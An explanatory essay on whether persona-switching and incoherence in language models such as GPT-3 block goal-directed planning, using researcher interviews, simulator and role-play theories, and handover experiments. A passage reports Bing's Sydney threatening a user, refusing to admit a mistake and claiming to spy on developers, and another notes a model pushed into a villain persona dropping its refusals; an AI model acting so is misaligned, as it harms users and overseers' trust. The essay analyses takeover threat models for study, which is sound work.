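# Persona-switching and incoherence in language models as an obstacle to goal-directed behaviour

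## The argument from GPT-3's many personalities

A language model is a computer program that has learned from a large body of text to predict how a text continues. The same model can write as a tax lawyer, an angry football fan or a talking animal. Each of these is a persona, a character with its own traits, beliefs and aims that the model's output expresses for a stretch of text. Early language models were prone to persona-switching, a change of persona that nobody asked for.

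In 2022 an AI researcher argued that GPT-3, then the best-known language model, had too many personalities for any one of them to make a plan and carry it out. The conclusion was reassuring because much of the worry about advanced AI concerns systems that pursue a goal over a long period and against people's wishes. Such a system would need goal-directed behaviour, meaning it would have to choose actions because they bring about an outcome and adjust them when circumstances change. Critics replied that a prompt can hold a personality steady, that different personalities would often make the same choices, and that the push for more capable systems would also make them more coherent. The dispute has continued since GPT-3, partly because people use "incoherence" for several different failings, and a system can overcome one while still having another.

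### How GPT-3 produced text

OpenAI released GPT-3 in 2020. In 2021, Spencer Greenberg, host of the podcast Clearer Thinking, described it as a program that only takes English text and tries to generate the text likely to come next. It had learned to do this from Wikipedia, many websites, and books.

GPT-3 works in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. During training, it processes part of a real document and assigns a probability to every possible next token. A learning procedure then adjusts the model's internal numbers to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. OpenAI repeated this over about 300 billion tokens. A language model with only this training, such as the original GPT-3, is called a base model. The procedure does not favour one author over another. To predict well, the model has to continue a contract as a lawyer would and a forum quarrel as the quarreller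 would, so a good predictor of very many people's text can continue in the voice of almost any of them.

To use such a model, a person gives it a prompt, the text it has to continue. The software picks one next token, adds it to the text, feeds the longer text back in, and repeats. A run is one continuous episode of this activity, from the starting prompt to the end. Picking the token is called sampling, because the software draws at random according to the model's probabilities. A setting called temperature controls how random the draw is. If the model gives token *i* the score *z*ᵢ, then at temperature *T* the probability of drawing that token is

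exp(*z*ᵢ / *T*) / Σⱼ exp(*z*ⱼ / *T*).

*Experiments testing GPT-3's ability at commonsense reasoning*, by Marcus and Davis, reports 157 tests from August 2020, most of them run at temperatures of both 0 and 0.7. GPT-3 always returns its most probable result at 0, but may not at 0.7. If one token is twice as probable as another at a temperature of 1, it is about 2.7 times as probable at 0.7, and as the temperature approaches 0, the probability of choosing the most likely token approaches 1.

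A model's context window is the amount of text it can take into account at once. GPT-3's was 2,048 tokens, or roughly 1,500 words, including both the prompt and the output. Once a text grew longer than the window, its opening lines dropped out, along with anything in them that established who was supposed to be speaking.

AI Weirdness' *Interview with a squirrel* shows how much those opening lines could shape GPT-3's answers. Other people had published conversations in which GPT-3 described being conscious. The post gave GPT-3 an introduction announcing an interview with an advanced AI that was secretly a squirrel, added a reporter's questions, and left the model to fill in the answers. GPT-3 described the excitement of running, jumping and eating all day. It described a squirrel's inner life as readily as a machine's, which is good evidence that the character came from the prompt and makes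 the descriptions poor evidence that GPT-3 had either kind of inner life.

Most people now use language models only after post-training, the further training that turns a base model into an assistant or agent. Post-training uses examples of good answers, human feedback, or reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks many times and the procedure strengthens whatever led to success. Reinforcement learning can instil habits that no programmer specified. In a conversation published by Persuasion, the computer scientist David Bau gave the example of models that write notes to themselves halfway through a problem, which they learned to do in training because it led to more correct answers.

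In this field, an agent is a system that acts, observes the result and acts again. A language model becomes an agent when someone connects it to tools such as a web browser or a command line. In *Shoshannah Tekofsky on how AI agents suck at personality tests*, an interview on the blog Thing of Things, Tekofsky describes the AI Village, a project in which ten language models run continuously on their own computers and pursue different goals. By contrast, most people who used GPT-3 in early 2022 used it only to complete text.

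### The interview labelled 7ujun

The argument comes from 97 interviews with AI researchers that Vael Gates, then a postdoctoral fellow at Stanford, held in February and March 2022. Gates released the first eleven that May in *Transcripts of interviews with AI researchers* (Gates, 2022), most of them anonymous and each under a short code. Gates had sent the researchers unsolicited invitations, paid them for their time, and talked with each for 40 to 60 minutes, presenting reasons to worry about long-term risks from AI and asking for reactions. Six of the eleven had papers accepted in 2021 at NeurIPS or ICML, two of the main machine-learning conferences. Gates chose the other five, who were generally more senior, because they seemed particularly useful to talk to about safety.

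Neither group is a fair sample of the profession. Gates recalled that fewer than one in twenty of the conference authors answered the invitation, which skewed the sample towards people who were sociable or wanted the money. Gates wrote under the transcripts that the five hand-picked researchers had thought "uncommonly much" about alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue what people intend. A later announcement, *“AI Risk Discussions” website*, presented a collection of 83 transcripts and a quantitative analysis by Maheen Shermohammed. Some of the most common objections in that analysis were that ordinary AI development would solve the alignment problem, that humans have alignment problems too, and that testing would catch faults before release. An argument from the many personalities of language models is not on the list of common replies. It is one researcher's idea and is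 interesting for its content, since the survey gives it no added authority.

Gates tended to steer these conversations towards a stock scenario. In *Interview with cvgig, on 3/24/22*, another of the first eleven, Gates first asked whether there would ever be very general systems, "like a CEO AI or a scientist AI". Gates then described a hypothetical CEO AI that could plan over many steps and had a model of itself, and whose owner had told it to maximise profits without running out of money or exploiting people. Gates asked whether such a system would do what its designers meant or only what they had managed to specify. The researcher agreed at once that highly intelligent systems would fail to optimise exactly what their designers intended, and that this was dangerous. Both assumed that the machine would be a planner with one lasting set of aims.

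Interviewee 7ujun did not accept that. They used GPT-3 as an example and, for ease of language, spoke of "one of its personalities". If this personality wanted something in the world, whether to kill all the humans or something mundane, how much would the others "interfere with its ability to create and execute plans"? The interviewee considered this a pressingly important question. They thought the interference was serious enough to be a central limitation of the technology, and that it held GPT-3 back in ordinary uses too. They also had experiments in mind that might settle the matter, but Gates did not ask what they were.

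About 35 minutes into the conversation, Gates suggested that with enough data one could train the model on a single personality, and then there would be no reason to worry about its having different agents in it. Gates conceded that nobody has that much data. The interviewee replied that this was a very "large amount of text", and the two worked out roughly how much. The gap is easy to reproduce. A person who wrote 2,000 words every day for sixty years would produce about 44 million words. GPT-3 was trained on 300 billion tokens, or roughly 225 billion words, which is as much as some five thousand such people would write.

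People learn to write from far less text than GPT-3 did. The interviewee seemed to attribute this to people's ability to interact with the world, which would make it hard for a program trained only on text to learn as efficiently. Readers who commented on the transcript did not find this convincing, but one of them raised a separate problem that more efficient learning would not solve. A person's writings leave out most of what the person knows. Someone may have learned a lot about George Washington without writing any of it down, and a model trained from scratch on that person's writings could not recover it.

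One could fill the gap by recording what the person has seen, heard and read, perhaps through a lifetime of video, but this would put other people's words, and so their personalities, back into the training data. It is more practical to train on everything first and then on one person, but this has a similar result because the later training doesn't necessarily erase what the model learned earlier.

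We probably can't build a model that has only one personality, at least if it has to know much about the world, but we may not need one. A novelist can write convincing dialogue for a murderer and a bishop and still carry out their own plans. Planning requires one persona to stay in control for as long as the plan takes, and a model's ability to produce other personas doesn't tell us whether one will.

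### The argument in four premises

The 7ujun interviewee was talking, not writing a paper, and never set the reasoning out in steps. As an argument about danger from AI it needs four premises:

1. A language model such as GPT-3 switches among many personalities.
2. This switching prevents any of the personalities from forming a plan and executing it.
3. A dangerous autonomous system must be able to form and execute such plans.
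4. The condition will last as systems improve.

The first three premises imply that GPT-3 was not a dangerous autonomous system, but Gates had not suggested that it was. The interview questions were about a time fifty or more years ahead, and the CEO scenario described a machine that did not exist. The first three premises are only about one model from 2020, so the argument can't reassure anyone about future machines without premise 4, the claim that the condition will last.

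Premise 1 began as an observation, which was fair for a base model with a thin prompt. Its scope was narrow even then, because OpenAI had made post-trained versions of GPT-3 the default for its customers in January 2022, a few weeks before the interviews. The interviewee also observed only the model's text. One commentator on the transcript worried that, even if the text is incoherent, training might be building a more consistent tendency somewhere nobody has yet thought to look. That worry is hard to test and should not count for much without evidence, but it does show that premise 1 claims more about the model than the interviewee saw.

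The interviewee's question concerned premise 2, and asked how far switching interferes with goal-directed behaviour. There is a good general reason to expect some interference. Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, argued in *Self-Models and Self-Consistency* that carrying out a plan takes self-discipline, which requires enough consistency to predict, at least to some extent, what one is likely to do later. His example was a person who makes clever plans but rarely carries them out, because they are wrong about how they will behave. A model that may switch personas by its next paragraph looks like an extreme case. But Minsky required predictability only "to some extent", and people meet that standard even though they are moody, forgetful and conflicted. If switching only makes a plan less likely to succeed, premise 2 as written is false, and only a weaker claim about how often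 plans fail is left. That claim is much less reassuring when a system can easily retry a failed plan.

The word "autonomous" limits the scope of premise 3. The premise does not cover misuse, because a person who uses a language model to help with a crime supplies the persistence that the model lacks. Within that scope it is plausible, since the scenarios that worried Gates involve a machine steering towards an outcome over many steps, and a machine that cannot do this will not bring them about in that way.

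Premise 4 is a forecast, and the interview contains little direct support for it. The closest support is the exchange about single-author training, which rules out one proposed fix. The interviewee was also pessimistic about deep reinforcement learning, which was then the obvious route to machines that act rather than only write. However, the interviewee said that incoherence made GPT-3 worse at its job, which gives developers a strong reason to remove it.

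### Four kinds of incoherence

"Incoherent" was a natural word for GPT-3's output in 2022, but it covered at least four things that have different causes and that researchers measure differently.

- Outcome variance: the same model, given the same task again, does something different. In *GPT-3 Gems*, a collection of the model's outputs on the forum LessWrong, one character in a story objects that another's scheme for putting AIs into robot bodies is needlessly complicated; when the experimenter ran the prompt again, a coherent and correct explanation came out only about half the time.
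- Drift: a model's persona or goal changes in the course of one run. A text that opens as a patient tutor's explanation of fractions ends as a rant about schools.
- Preference incoherence: no single consistent ranking of outcomes can explain all of a model's choices. Offered two drinks at a time, it takes tea over coffee, coffee over water, and water over tea.
- Execution failure: a model keeps its goal but does not carry the plan through. An agent with instructions to book the cheapest flight finds it, and then enters the wrong date.

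Outcome variance and drift can each occur without the other. Suppose GPT-3, at a temperature of 0, is given the opening of a business plan for a bakery, and the text turns after a page into a customer's review of the bakery, and after another page into an advertisement for ovens. A second run would produce the same text word for word, so there is drift but no outcome variance. If the squirrel interview is run twice at a temperature of 0.7, the outcomes can vary without drift, since one squirrel might talk about acorns and the other about dogs while each remains a squirrel to the last line.

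A similar contrast holds for the other two. The drinker of tea, coffee and water has circular preferences but may place every order correctly. The flight-booking agent can send its owner to the airport on the wrong day even if its preferences are coherent.

Premise 1, that the model switches personalities, is a claim about drift if the switch happens within a run. A switch between runs appears as outcome variance, because the second run may begin with a different character from the first. A plan that can be carried out in a single run is exposed only to drift, but anything much longer than GPT-3's 1,500-word window had to continue over several runs and was therefore exposed to both. The premise is less directly related to preference incoherence. If the personalities have different preferences, no single ranking will explain the choices of the model as a whole, even if each personality's own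 choices are consistent.

According to premise 2, plans go unfinished because of drift, or a change of character from one run to the next. From the outside, this is easy to confuse with execution failure. When GPT-3 abandoned a business plan halfway, it may have switched to a different character, or the same character may have lost track of the plan. The 7ujun argument depends on the first explanation. If the second accounts for most of the unfinished plans, then the main obstacle was never the many personalities, and better memory or more skill might remove it without changing them.

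Premise 3 is only about whether a system finishes long plans, not why it does or doesn't. It does not require consistent preferences or the same behaviour on every attempt. Evidence for premise 4 therefore has to show that improved systems still lose their goal, or fail to carry it through, on tasks long enough to be dangerous. A model that takes a different approach on each run but always achieves its goal would not support premise 4.

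## What it means for a language model to switch personas

Premise 1 of the 7ujun argument is that a model like GPT-3 switches among many personalities. GPT-3 learned to predict the text of very many people and could continue in almost any of their voices, but something had to determine which one. Training documents seldom describe their author, so a model can only predict them well by picking up clues about the writer from the text so far.

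### Working out who is writing

Bayes' rule describes the best possible use of such clues. If *a* is a possible author and *x* is the text so far, then

P(*a* | *x*) = P(*x* | *a*) P(*a*) / Σ_b P(*x* | *b*) P(*b*).

P(*a*) is the prior probability of author *a*, before any of the text is known, and P(*x* | *a*) is the probability that this author would write *x*. The sum is over all possible authors *b*. The rule is easier to use with odds. The posterior odds on an author are the prior odds multiplied by how many times more likely the text is if that author wrote it than if someone else did.

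Suppose an author has a prior probability of 1 in 1,000, and each token of the text is 8 times as likely if this author wrote it as if someone else did. The odds start at 1 to 999, and after *n* tokens they are 8ⁿ to 999. One token raises the author's probability to 0.8%, two to 6%, three to 34%, four to about 80%, and six to over 99%. An author a thousand times rarer would need only three or four more tokens to reach the same probability. The figure of 8 is an illustration, and real tokens vary a lot. Almost everyone writes "the", so it is very weak evidence, whereas a famous name followed by "says" can be enough to identify the author.

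GPT-3 contains no list of authors, and nobody programmed it to apply Bayes' rule. The rule describes the predictions of an ideal model, and training pushes a real one towards them. An ideal model would predict the next token by averaging over the authors who are still possible:

P(next | *x*) = Σₐ P(*a* | *x*) P(next | *a*, *x*).

An empty prompt gives no clues about the author, so every kind of author in the training text is still possible. The software draws the first token at random. That token fits some authors better than others, so it becomes a clue for the tokens that follow. Within a sentence or two, the run has usually settled on one kind of author, and the next run, with different random draws, settles on another. A specific prompt mostly settles the author before the software draws any tokens, which is why the model in the AI Weirdness interview spoke as a squirrel from its first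 answer.

Suppose every training document has exactly one author. The same formula then implies that an ideal model sampling one token at a time produces the same distribution of texts as picking an author at random and having that author write the whole document. Such a model would show a lot of outcome variance, since each run could have a different author, but it would never drift from one author to another within a document.

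Drift in GPT-3 therefore needs another explanation, and there are several. Many web pages change authors partway down, for instance where an article ends and its comments begin, and a good predictor will reproduce this. GPT-3 was also far from an ideal predictor, and it could not see the opening of any text too long for its context window. Finally, in a conversation the user keeps adding text, some of which may suggest a different character.

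### Three accounts of the same idea

Researchers and essayists developed this idea around the time of the 7ujun interview and over the following year. Their accounts are mainly about models trained to predict text, and are better read as statements of the idea than as findings about the heavily post-trained models of 2026.

*Language Models as Agent Models* (Andreas, 2022) gives the most formal version and tests it on an imaginary encyclopedia. Some of its authors believed one set of propositions, A, others believed a different set, B, and a third group believed everything in both sets, including the contradictions. Each article had a single author. Andreas generated 10,000 articles of ten propositions each and trained a small neural network to predict them without author labels.

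The encyclopedia as a whole contradicted itself, and so did the network's combined output. But 31% of the individual articles the network generated were consistent with an A author and 33% with a B author, and only the remaining 36% required an author who believed both sets. The network also represented the type of author internally, since a simple statistical test on its internal state at the fifth token identified the type with 98% accuracy. When Andreas started the network in the average state for A articles, it produced A-type text 89% of the time. This is good evidence that a predictor can learn to model separate, consistent authors from text that is inconsistent as a whole, although real authors are much harder to model than lists of propositions.

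Early writers on AI safety had imagined agents with built-in goals, genies that follow orders, and oracles that answer questions. *Simulators*, an essay published in September 2022 by a writer using the name Janus, argued that GPT is more like the laws of physics than any of these, because those laws govern how everything moves but have no goals. In Janus's account, GPT is a simulator that supplies rules for how text continues, while the characters in the text, called simulacra, are what may have goals. Calling GPT a simulator means only that applying its rules repeatedly moves a text forward as a simulation moves a scene forward, and does not imply that GPT contains a working copy of an author's mind.

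Astral Codex Ten retells a story from Janus's essay about a user who asked GPT a question and got a poor answer, then asked how a super-smart AI would answer it and got a good one. On Janus's account, GPT was at first continuing a text in which somebody answers a question, rather than trying to answer the question itself, and nothing in that text suggested that the person answering was clever.

In *Role-Play with Large Language Models*, Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023) compare a chatbot to an actor. A chatbot built on a base model begins with a hidden prompt that describes a character, and the model plays that character. Because the model is not committed to one part in advance, as an actor who has studied a part would be, they liken it more specifically to a performer in improvisational theatre. At any moment many characters fit the text so far, and they call this spread of possibilities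 a superposition, which corresponds to the probabilities P(*a* | *x*) in Bayes' rule. Each new piece of text rules some characters out.

They illustrate this with the game of twenty questions, in which one player thinks of an object and the other guesses it by asking yes-or-no questions. A person who plays fairly picks an object at the start and sticks to it, whereas the model only keeps its answers consistent with its earlier ones. If the guesser gives up and asks for the object, the model names one that fits, but if the guesser regenerates that reply, the model will sometimes name a different object that fits just as well. A player who had picked an object at the start would name the same one both times. *Demystifying the oracle (2026)* describes a web version of the game that lets students see this for themselves.

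Shanahan and colleagues also point out that this is easy to fix. The chatbot can write down the object at the start, in a note hidden from the guesser, and take the note into account in every later answer. The same should work for a persona. A model that has not settled on one can be given a written description or write its own, and the description then stays in the text it continues.

### The crowd and its members

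A reader who commented on the 7ujun transcript agreed that GPT-3 was like a crowd of agents picked at random from the internet, but thought the interviewee had drawn the wrong conclusion. The crowd is incoherent, as is humanity as a whole, but this does not show that any one member is incoherent. The interviewee had shown only that GPT-3's characters differ from one another, and needed to show that no character it could produce was coherent.

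The reader added that very little text is needed to specify a character, since a famous name and the word "says" come to about four tokens. When they tried their own pen name, GPT-3 continued by recommending some essays on rationality, which fit their interests but, as the reader admitted, did not identify them very precisely. Specifying someone less well known than Napoleon takes more text.

I think the reply succeeds against the inference from the crowd to its members, and the encyclopedia is a clear counterexample to that inference.

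It leaves open how coherent the members are. The third group of encyclopedia authors believed contradictory things, so a faithful imitation of one of them would contradict itself. Andreas also quotes a version of GPT-3 writing, at its most predictable setting, that the narrator never ate grilled cheese before their mother died, and then that she always made it for them as a child. In 2022, a prompt could produce a recognisable character, but that character might contradict itself within three sentences. Premise 1 therefore still holds for GPT-3 when the prompt didn't specify a persona. When the prompt did specify one, the premise supports only the weaker claim that GPT-3 didn't keep to it reliably.

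### When a change of voice is a change of persona

A novelist who writes lines for a murderer and a bishop changes voice with every line but is still one writer. One sign of this is that an earlier voice returns with its knowledge and aims intact, so the bishop still remembers in chapter nine what the murderer confessed in chapter two. By contrast, when a language model's business plan for a bakery turns into a customer's review and then an advertisement, the voice that was writing the plan never returns.

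The sign is not perfect. A base model may start writing as a diarist and then reveal that the diary is an extract in a detective story. One novelist could have written all of it, so in a sense the author has not changed. But anyone relying on the diarist to finish a task can no longer do so. For the 7ujun argument, the persona that matters is the one that holds the plan, so this counts as a switch.

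If an actor playing a Victorian butler says "no worries, mate", the actor still means to play a butler and has only made a mistake in the performance. According to Shanahan and colleagues, a base model has no equivalent of the actor behind its roles. Users who coax a chatbot into abuse have brought out another role, not its true self. So if a base model playing the butler slips once and recovers, it has played the butler badly, but if it never recovers, it has switched to another persona.

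Post-training may have made the comparison with an actor more apt. Beckmann and Butlin (2026), in *Where is the Mind?*, cite work in which an assistant playing the Harry Potter villain Voldemort still refused harmful requests, while a model that researchers had pushed more deeply into the character did not. In the first case, the assistant seems to have kept its own values while playing the role.

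The best-known persona switch within a conversation happened in February 2023, when Microsoft added a chatbot to its search engine, Bing. The chatbot was based on a version of GPT-4 and had a secret name, Sydney. It mostly answered as a helpful assistant would, but Petillo, introducing an interview with the AI safety researcher Robert Kralisch, lists some exceptions. The chatbot threatened a user after learning his name and recognising him as someone who tests AI systems for faults. It refused to admit a simple mistake and insisted that it had been a "good Bing". It also claimed to have spied on its developers through their webcams. Other users reported that it had declared its love for them.

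The mechanism in the worked example can account for this. Microsoft's hidden prompt described a helpful assistant, but Shanahan and colleagues note that the ensuing conversation can extend or overwrite such a description. Suppose the prompt makes a helpful assistant 1,000 times as probable as a rejected lover, and each exchange then doubles the lover's probability relative to the assistant's. After ten exchanges the two are about equal. The chatbot's own replies also count as clues, so one strange answer makes the next more likely. The training text also contains many rejected lovers and rogue AIs for the model to imitate. Microsoft first responded by limiting the length of conversations, which is sensible if the problem builds up with each exchange, but doesn't change the model itself.

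Sydney is strong evidence that a persona could change within a single run, even in a commercial product, when the company did not intend it and the user may not have either. It is weaker evidence that a model has many personalities, because users kept meeting much the same character, which one would not expect if each conversation drew an unrelated persona from internet text. Kralisch recalled that Sydney would reveal its name to users, yet often became angry if someone used the name first in a new conversation. Microsoft's hidden prompt, which gave every conversation the same starting point, may explain part of this consistency.

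### What the single thing would be

Users may have met the same Sydney in every conversation or a different one each time, depending on what counts as one thing. Philosophers call this the individuation problem. It matters here because anyone who says "the model has many personalities" assumes that a single thing has them all.

We can discuss persona-switching without deciding whether language models have minds. Chalmers, in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models* (2025), speaks of quasi-beliefs and quasi-desires, which a system has if it behaves in the right way, whatever is going on inside it. *Fictionalism about Personas* goes further and treats personas as fictional characters that the model generates. The 7ujun argument is about what a system does, so it can be stated in either vocabulary.

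Beckmann and Butlin report that Chalmers rejects the model itself as the single thing that switches personas, partly because the same model behaves so differently in different contexts that no one description of its character fits. Goldstein and Lederman (2025) reach a similar conclusion for a different reason. They hold that a system has beliefs and desires if attributing them predicts its behaviour well enough, and that no simple set of them predicts everything a model does. The attribution works better for a single running instance, which mostly acts as a helpful, honest and harmless assistant with some extra goals from its prompt.

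One conversation may pass through machines in New York, Texas and California, while each machine handles many other conversations at once, so a running instance is not a particular computer. Philosophers use the term "virtual instance" for the model as it runs on one conversation, wherever the computing takes place. Chalmers instead identifies the individual with the thread of the conversation, which continues even if the company swaps in a different model partway through.

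The philosopher Jonathan Birch thinks that nothing persists through a conversation. As Keeling and Street (2026) summarise his reasoning, several copies of a model may contribute to one character in one conversation, so there is no continuous mind to identify with that character. Beckmann and Butlin reply that more than the written transcript connects one step to the next. As a model processes each token, it stores intermediate results and uses them to predict later tokens. In their example, Claude, Anthropic's model, was completing a rhyme for "grab it". An internal signal for "rabbit" was active before Claude wrote the first word of the new line, and it influenced the words that led up to the rhyme. A different model that took over halfway through the line would have to build its own internal states from the transcript, and might well produce a different rhyme. Beckmann and Butlin conclude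 that a change of model ends the individual, so they favour the virtual instance over the thread.

They then add two candidates based on personas. Their case rests on research into persona vectors, directions in a model's internal activity that correspond to character traits. On the instance-persona view, an individual lasts for as long as one persona is active in one conversation. On the model-persona view, an individual is whatever within the model produces a given persona, wherever that persona appears. The views give different answers about a character like Sydney:

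| What the individual is | A new persona takes over mid-conversation | The same persona appears in another conversation |
|---|---|---|
| The model | Same individual | Same individual |
| The virtual instance | Same individual | Different individual |
| A persona within one instance | Different individual | Different individual |
| A persona across the whole model | Different individual | Same individual |

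Beckmann and Butlin support the virtual-instance view with the case of Phineas Gage, a railway worker whose character changed drastically after an iron rod went through his brain. People usually regard him as one man with a new personality, and he kept his memories, much as a new persona still has access to everything earlier in the conversation. By contrast, the model-persona view fits the natural thought that a user who brings back a favourite character in a fresh conversation has found the same character again. But it also implies that one individual can believe opposite things at the same time, if two users have told it different stories. It also needs personas to be distinct and stable enough to recognise from one conversation to the next. *This Is So Claude! (2026)* notes that Beckmann and Butlin regard the evidence for this as preliminary.

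For premise 1, the choice between these views affects how many personalities we count more than what they can do. A persona that takes over mid-conversation has access to the whole transcript, including any plan the previous persona wrote there, but may not share the aims behind that plan. A persona that reappears in a new conversation may have the same aims as before, but it won't have access to the plan unless someone has kept a record.

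## Whether a change of character spoils a plan

Premise 2 of the 7ujun argument is that switching among personalities stops any of them from forming and carrying out a plan. Whether this is true depends on what holding a plan requires of an agent, and on what happens to the plan when a different character takes over.

### What a plan asks of an agent

In his influential book *Intention, Plans, and Practical Reason* (1987), the philosopher Michael Bratman argued that an intention differs from even a strong desire because it is a commitment. Someone who merely wants to visit Boston on Thursday may want something else more by then, whereas someone who intends to go has settled the question. The intention then shapes their other decisions, so they have to work out how to get there and they turn down a lunch in Chicago that day. They can reconsider for a good reason, but they don't reopen the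 question every hour. Without this stability, buying a ticket would be pointless, since the buyer could not count on still wanting to travel.

A written plan can help a language model keep pursuing a goal after its character changes. If the plan includes a train's nine o'clock departure, any character who continues the text can see that it has to reach the station before nine. But the text alone doesn't guarantee that the character will want to catch the train.

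Christine Korsgaard, in *Personal Identity and the Unity of Agency* (1989), argued that a person is one agent for practical reasons. A person has only one body, so they have to reach a single decision when their motives conflict. Most things worth doing also take time, so people have to treat their later selves as the ones who will finish what they start. By this standard, a series of characters in one text could carry out a plan if each treated the previous one's decisions as its own, but not if each started afresh.

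Neither account requires the planner's personality to stay the same, so anyone defending premise 2 would have to show that a new character usually drops the plan it inherits.

### Why a new character might carry on

The reader who compared GPT-3 to a crowd of agents thought that new characters would usually carry on with the plan, because circumstances settle most choices. Someone who woke up in a chief executive's chair could in theory do anything, but the most valuable thing would probably be to deal with the problem a subordinate had just brought in. People might disagree about whether to become a chief executive, but that decision has already been made. The reader, who had drunk tea a few hours earlier, also predicted that if most people on Earth suddenly found themselves in the reader's body, they would soon head for the bathroom and would walk through the doorway to get there.

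The reader added that a record of the character's plans and current work would help each newcomer continue the project. With a language model, such a record also makes a similar character more likely to come next.

Engineers have since tested a related case by replacing the whole model partway through a task. This is a harsher test than a change of persona because the second model also has different skills, but it is milder in that both models are assistants with the same instructions and there is no reason for either to abandon the task.

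In one such experiment, SWE-bench (2025), the team behind a widely used test of software repair, had an agent choose randomly between GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4 at every step. Each model saw the full history of commands and results, including the other model's. On 50 tasks, GPT-5 alone solved 32 and Sonnet 4 alone solved 33, but the mixture solved 39. No other mixture beat its best member, and 50 tasks are too few to draw conclusions from small differences. Still, this mixture solved most of the tasks even though the model changed at about half of all steps.

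Handovers rarely spoiled a task in *TACIT-Switch* (2026) either. That system monitored a cheap model as it attempted 274 household tasks in a text-based simulation, and passed 254 of them to a stronger model partway through. Compared with letting the cheap model finish, the handovers turned 113 failures into successes and two successes into failures.

KC and Budathoki (2026), in *Handoff Debt*, measured how much the record itself contributes. They stopped a coding agent partway through a task and had a second agent continue from the same files, with or without an account of what the first had done. With the first agent's complete log, the second agent's median number of steps fell by 57–59%. The share of tasks solved rose by less, from 46% to 53% when both agents ran on the same model, and from 34% to 49% for the successor that gained the most. So the record saved second agents a lot of rediscovery,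 but many solved the task without it.

The stage of the work matters too. According to *AgentBaton* (2026), a weaker model was more likely to finish a stronger model's task once a working version existed, tests had produced some feedback, and the remaining work was narrow. This fits the example of the chief executive, since by then the important decisions have been made.

A record of earlier work can also hold back the model that takes over. *The Handoff Tax* (Ganz, Shpigel Nacson and colleagues, 2026) reports this effect when a stronger model took over coding tasks from a weaker one. In a pair of GPT models, the weaker model solved 59% of tasks alone and the stronger solved 84%. When the stronger model took over with the full transcript, it solved only 68%, compared with 80% when it received the edited files without the transcript. The effect was smaller for a pair of Claude models, at 69%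 with the transcript and 72% without. Weaker models that took over from stronger ones did better with the transcript. A record therefore helps when the earlier work was good, but it can lead a capable model to continue poor work.

### How many switches a plan can survive

Suppose a plan takes *n* steps, the chance of a new character taking over at each step is *s*, and a newcomer continues the plan with probability *c*. If one unwilling newcomer is enough to end the plan, it survives with probability

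(1 − *s*(1 − *c*))ⁿ.

If a model has a 2% chance of switching character at each step, it has a 13% chance of keeping its original character throughout a 100-step plan (0.98¹⁰⁰). This is also the plan's chance of lasting all 100 steps if every new character abandons it, as premise 2 in effect assumes. If 95% of new characters continue the plan, the chance of losing it at each step falls from 2% to 0.1%, and its chance of lasting rises to about 90% (0.999¹⁰⁰). If only half continue it, that chance is 37%.

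Longer plans are less likely to survive. Over 1,000 steps, the plan has a 37% chance of surviving if 95% of new characters would continue it, and almost no chance if it depends on its original character. To have an even chance, it would need about 96.5% of new characters to continue it.

These figures are illustrations, and two of the assumptions behind them are doubtful. A willing character may replace an unwilling one before the plan is harmed, which would make plans more robust than the formula implies. On the other hand, the formula assumes that a character is equally willing at every step, but one that would book a venue might refuse to forge a signature.

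### Choices on which characters disagree

The reader's reply works best when the situation affects a model's behaviour more than the character does. Wang, Lester and Srivastava (2026), in *The Story Shapes the Agent*, compared the two using three text games with the same underlying structure but different stories: a disease outbreak, a computer fault and a theft in a mansion. Three language models each played every game as ten different characters, including a methodical one and a sociable one. The story explained 5 to 31 times as much of the variation in how the models gathered information as the character did.

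This supports the reply, but the situation did not always push the models towards sensible choices. In two of the three stories, the action the story encouraged was associated with failure. Within a story, the choice of character also mattered a great deal. In the disease game, one model's success rate ranged from 0% to 100% depending on which character it played, although every character was trying to solve the same case.

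Characters may also have different aims. In *When Identity Overrides Incentives*, Manoranjan and Gaikwad (2026) had language models play an industrialist, a government, an activist and a citizen in imagined decisions about pollution. In 12 of the 53 scenarios, the payoffs favoured selfish choices that harmed everyone collectively. When the prompt gave the payoffs but didn't describe the characters, two of the four models reached the selfish outcome in 65–90% of runs. When it described each player's character and motives, the rate fell almost to zero. The other two models didn't reach that outcome in either case. The study compared described characters with none, so it doesn't show how often two described characters would disagree, and the models were small. But it does show that a character can outweigh clear incentives, whereas the example of the chief executive depends on incentives being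 decisive.

A new persona may also accept the aim but carry it out less carefully, which would be an execution failure. Ji, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *How Persona Conditioning Changes Open-Ended Task Execution*, gave eight models the same tasks with and without a persona. The persona made the content of their answers more expert, but it lowered their accuracy in following strict instructions by 17 to 30 percentage points in every model.

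A single step that newcomers might refuse can matter more than many routine ones. Suppose all newcomers would accept the first 50 steps of a plan, but half would refuse the next. If the chance of a character change is 2% per step, there is a 64% chance that a newcomer is in charge by then, so the plan fails at that step about 32% of the time. That is more than three times the failure rate over all 100 steps in the earlier example.

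Plans to harm people probably contain more of these contested steps than plans to repair software, so premise 2 has some force in the cases that matter most for safety. That force is limited because the new character depends on the transcript. If the transcript shows somebody plotting, the model is likely to continue it with a character who plots.

### Mistaking one's own action for an expert's

A model can also ruin a plan without changing character. *Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) analyses a fault called auto-suggestive delusion, in which a model treats its own actions as evidence about things it has never observed.

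*Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models* (Douglas, Karwowski and colleagues, 2024) explains it with the example of a stock trader who has private information about whether a stock is about to rise. She buys if it is and sells if it isn't, so she always makes a profit. A model learns from records of her trades and profits that leave out her private information.

Suppose the stock rises half the time. When the trader buys, Bayes' rule gives

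P(rise | she buys) = P(she buys | rise) P(rise) / P(she buys) = (1 × ½) / ½ = 1.

This is a correct inference about the trader. Now suppose the model trades in her place. She bought and sold equally often in the records it learned from, so it picks one at random. Its choice doesn't depend on the stock, so if it picks "buy", the chance of a rise is still ½. But in every record a profit followed the trade, so the model predicts a profit with certainty and is right only half the time.

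The remedy that Ortega and colleagues propose is to treat the model's own action as an intervention. Statisticians write this as do(buy), meaning that something outside the usual chain of causes set the action. An intervention is no evidence about what would normally have caused the action, so

P(rise | do(buy)) = P(rise) = ½.

The model can still learn from what happens after it buys. It just can't learn anything from the fact that it bought.

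A language model can make a similar mistake when generating text, by treating its own guess as fact. Douglas and colleagues imagine a model that doesn't know who wrote a research paper and guesses "Maxwell". Once the name is in the text, the model continues as if Maxwell were the author, because in its training data, people who named an author usually knew who it was.

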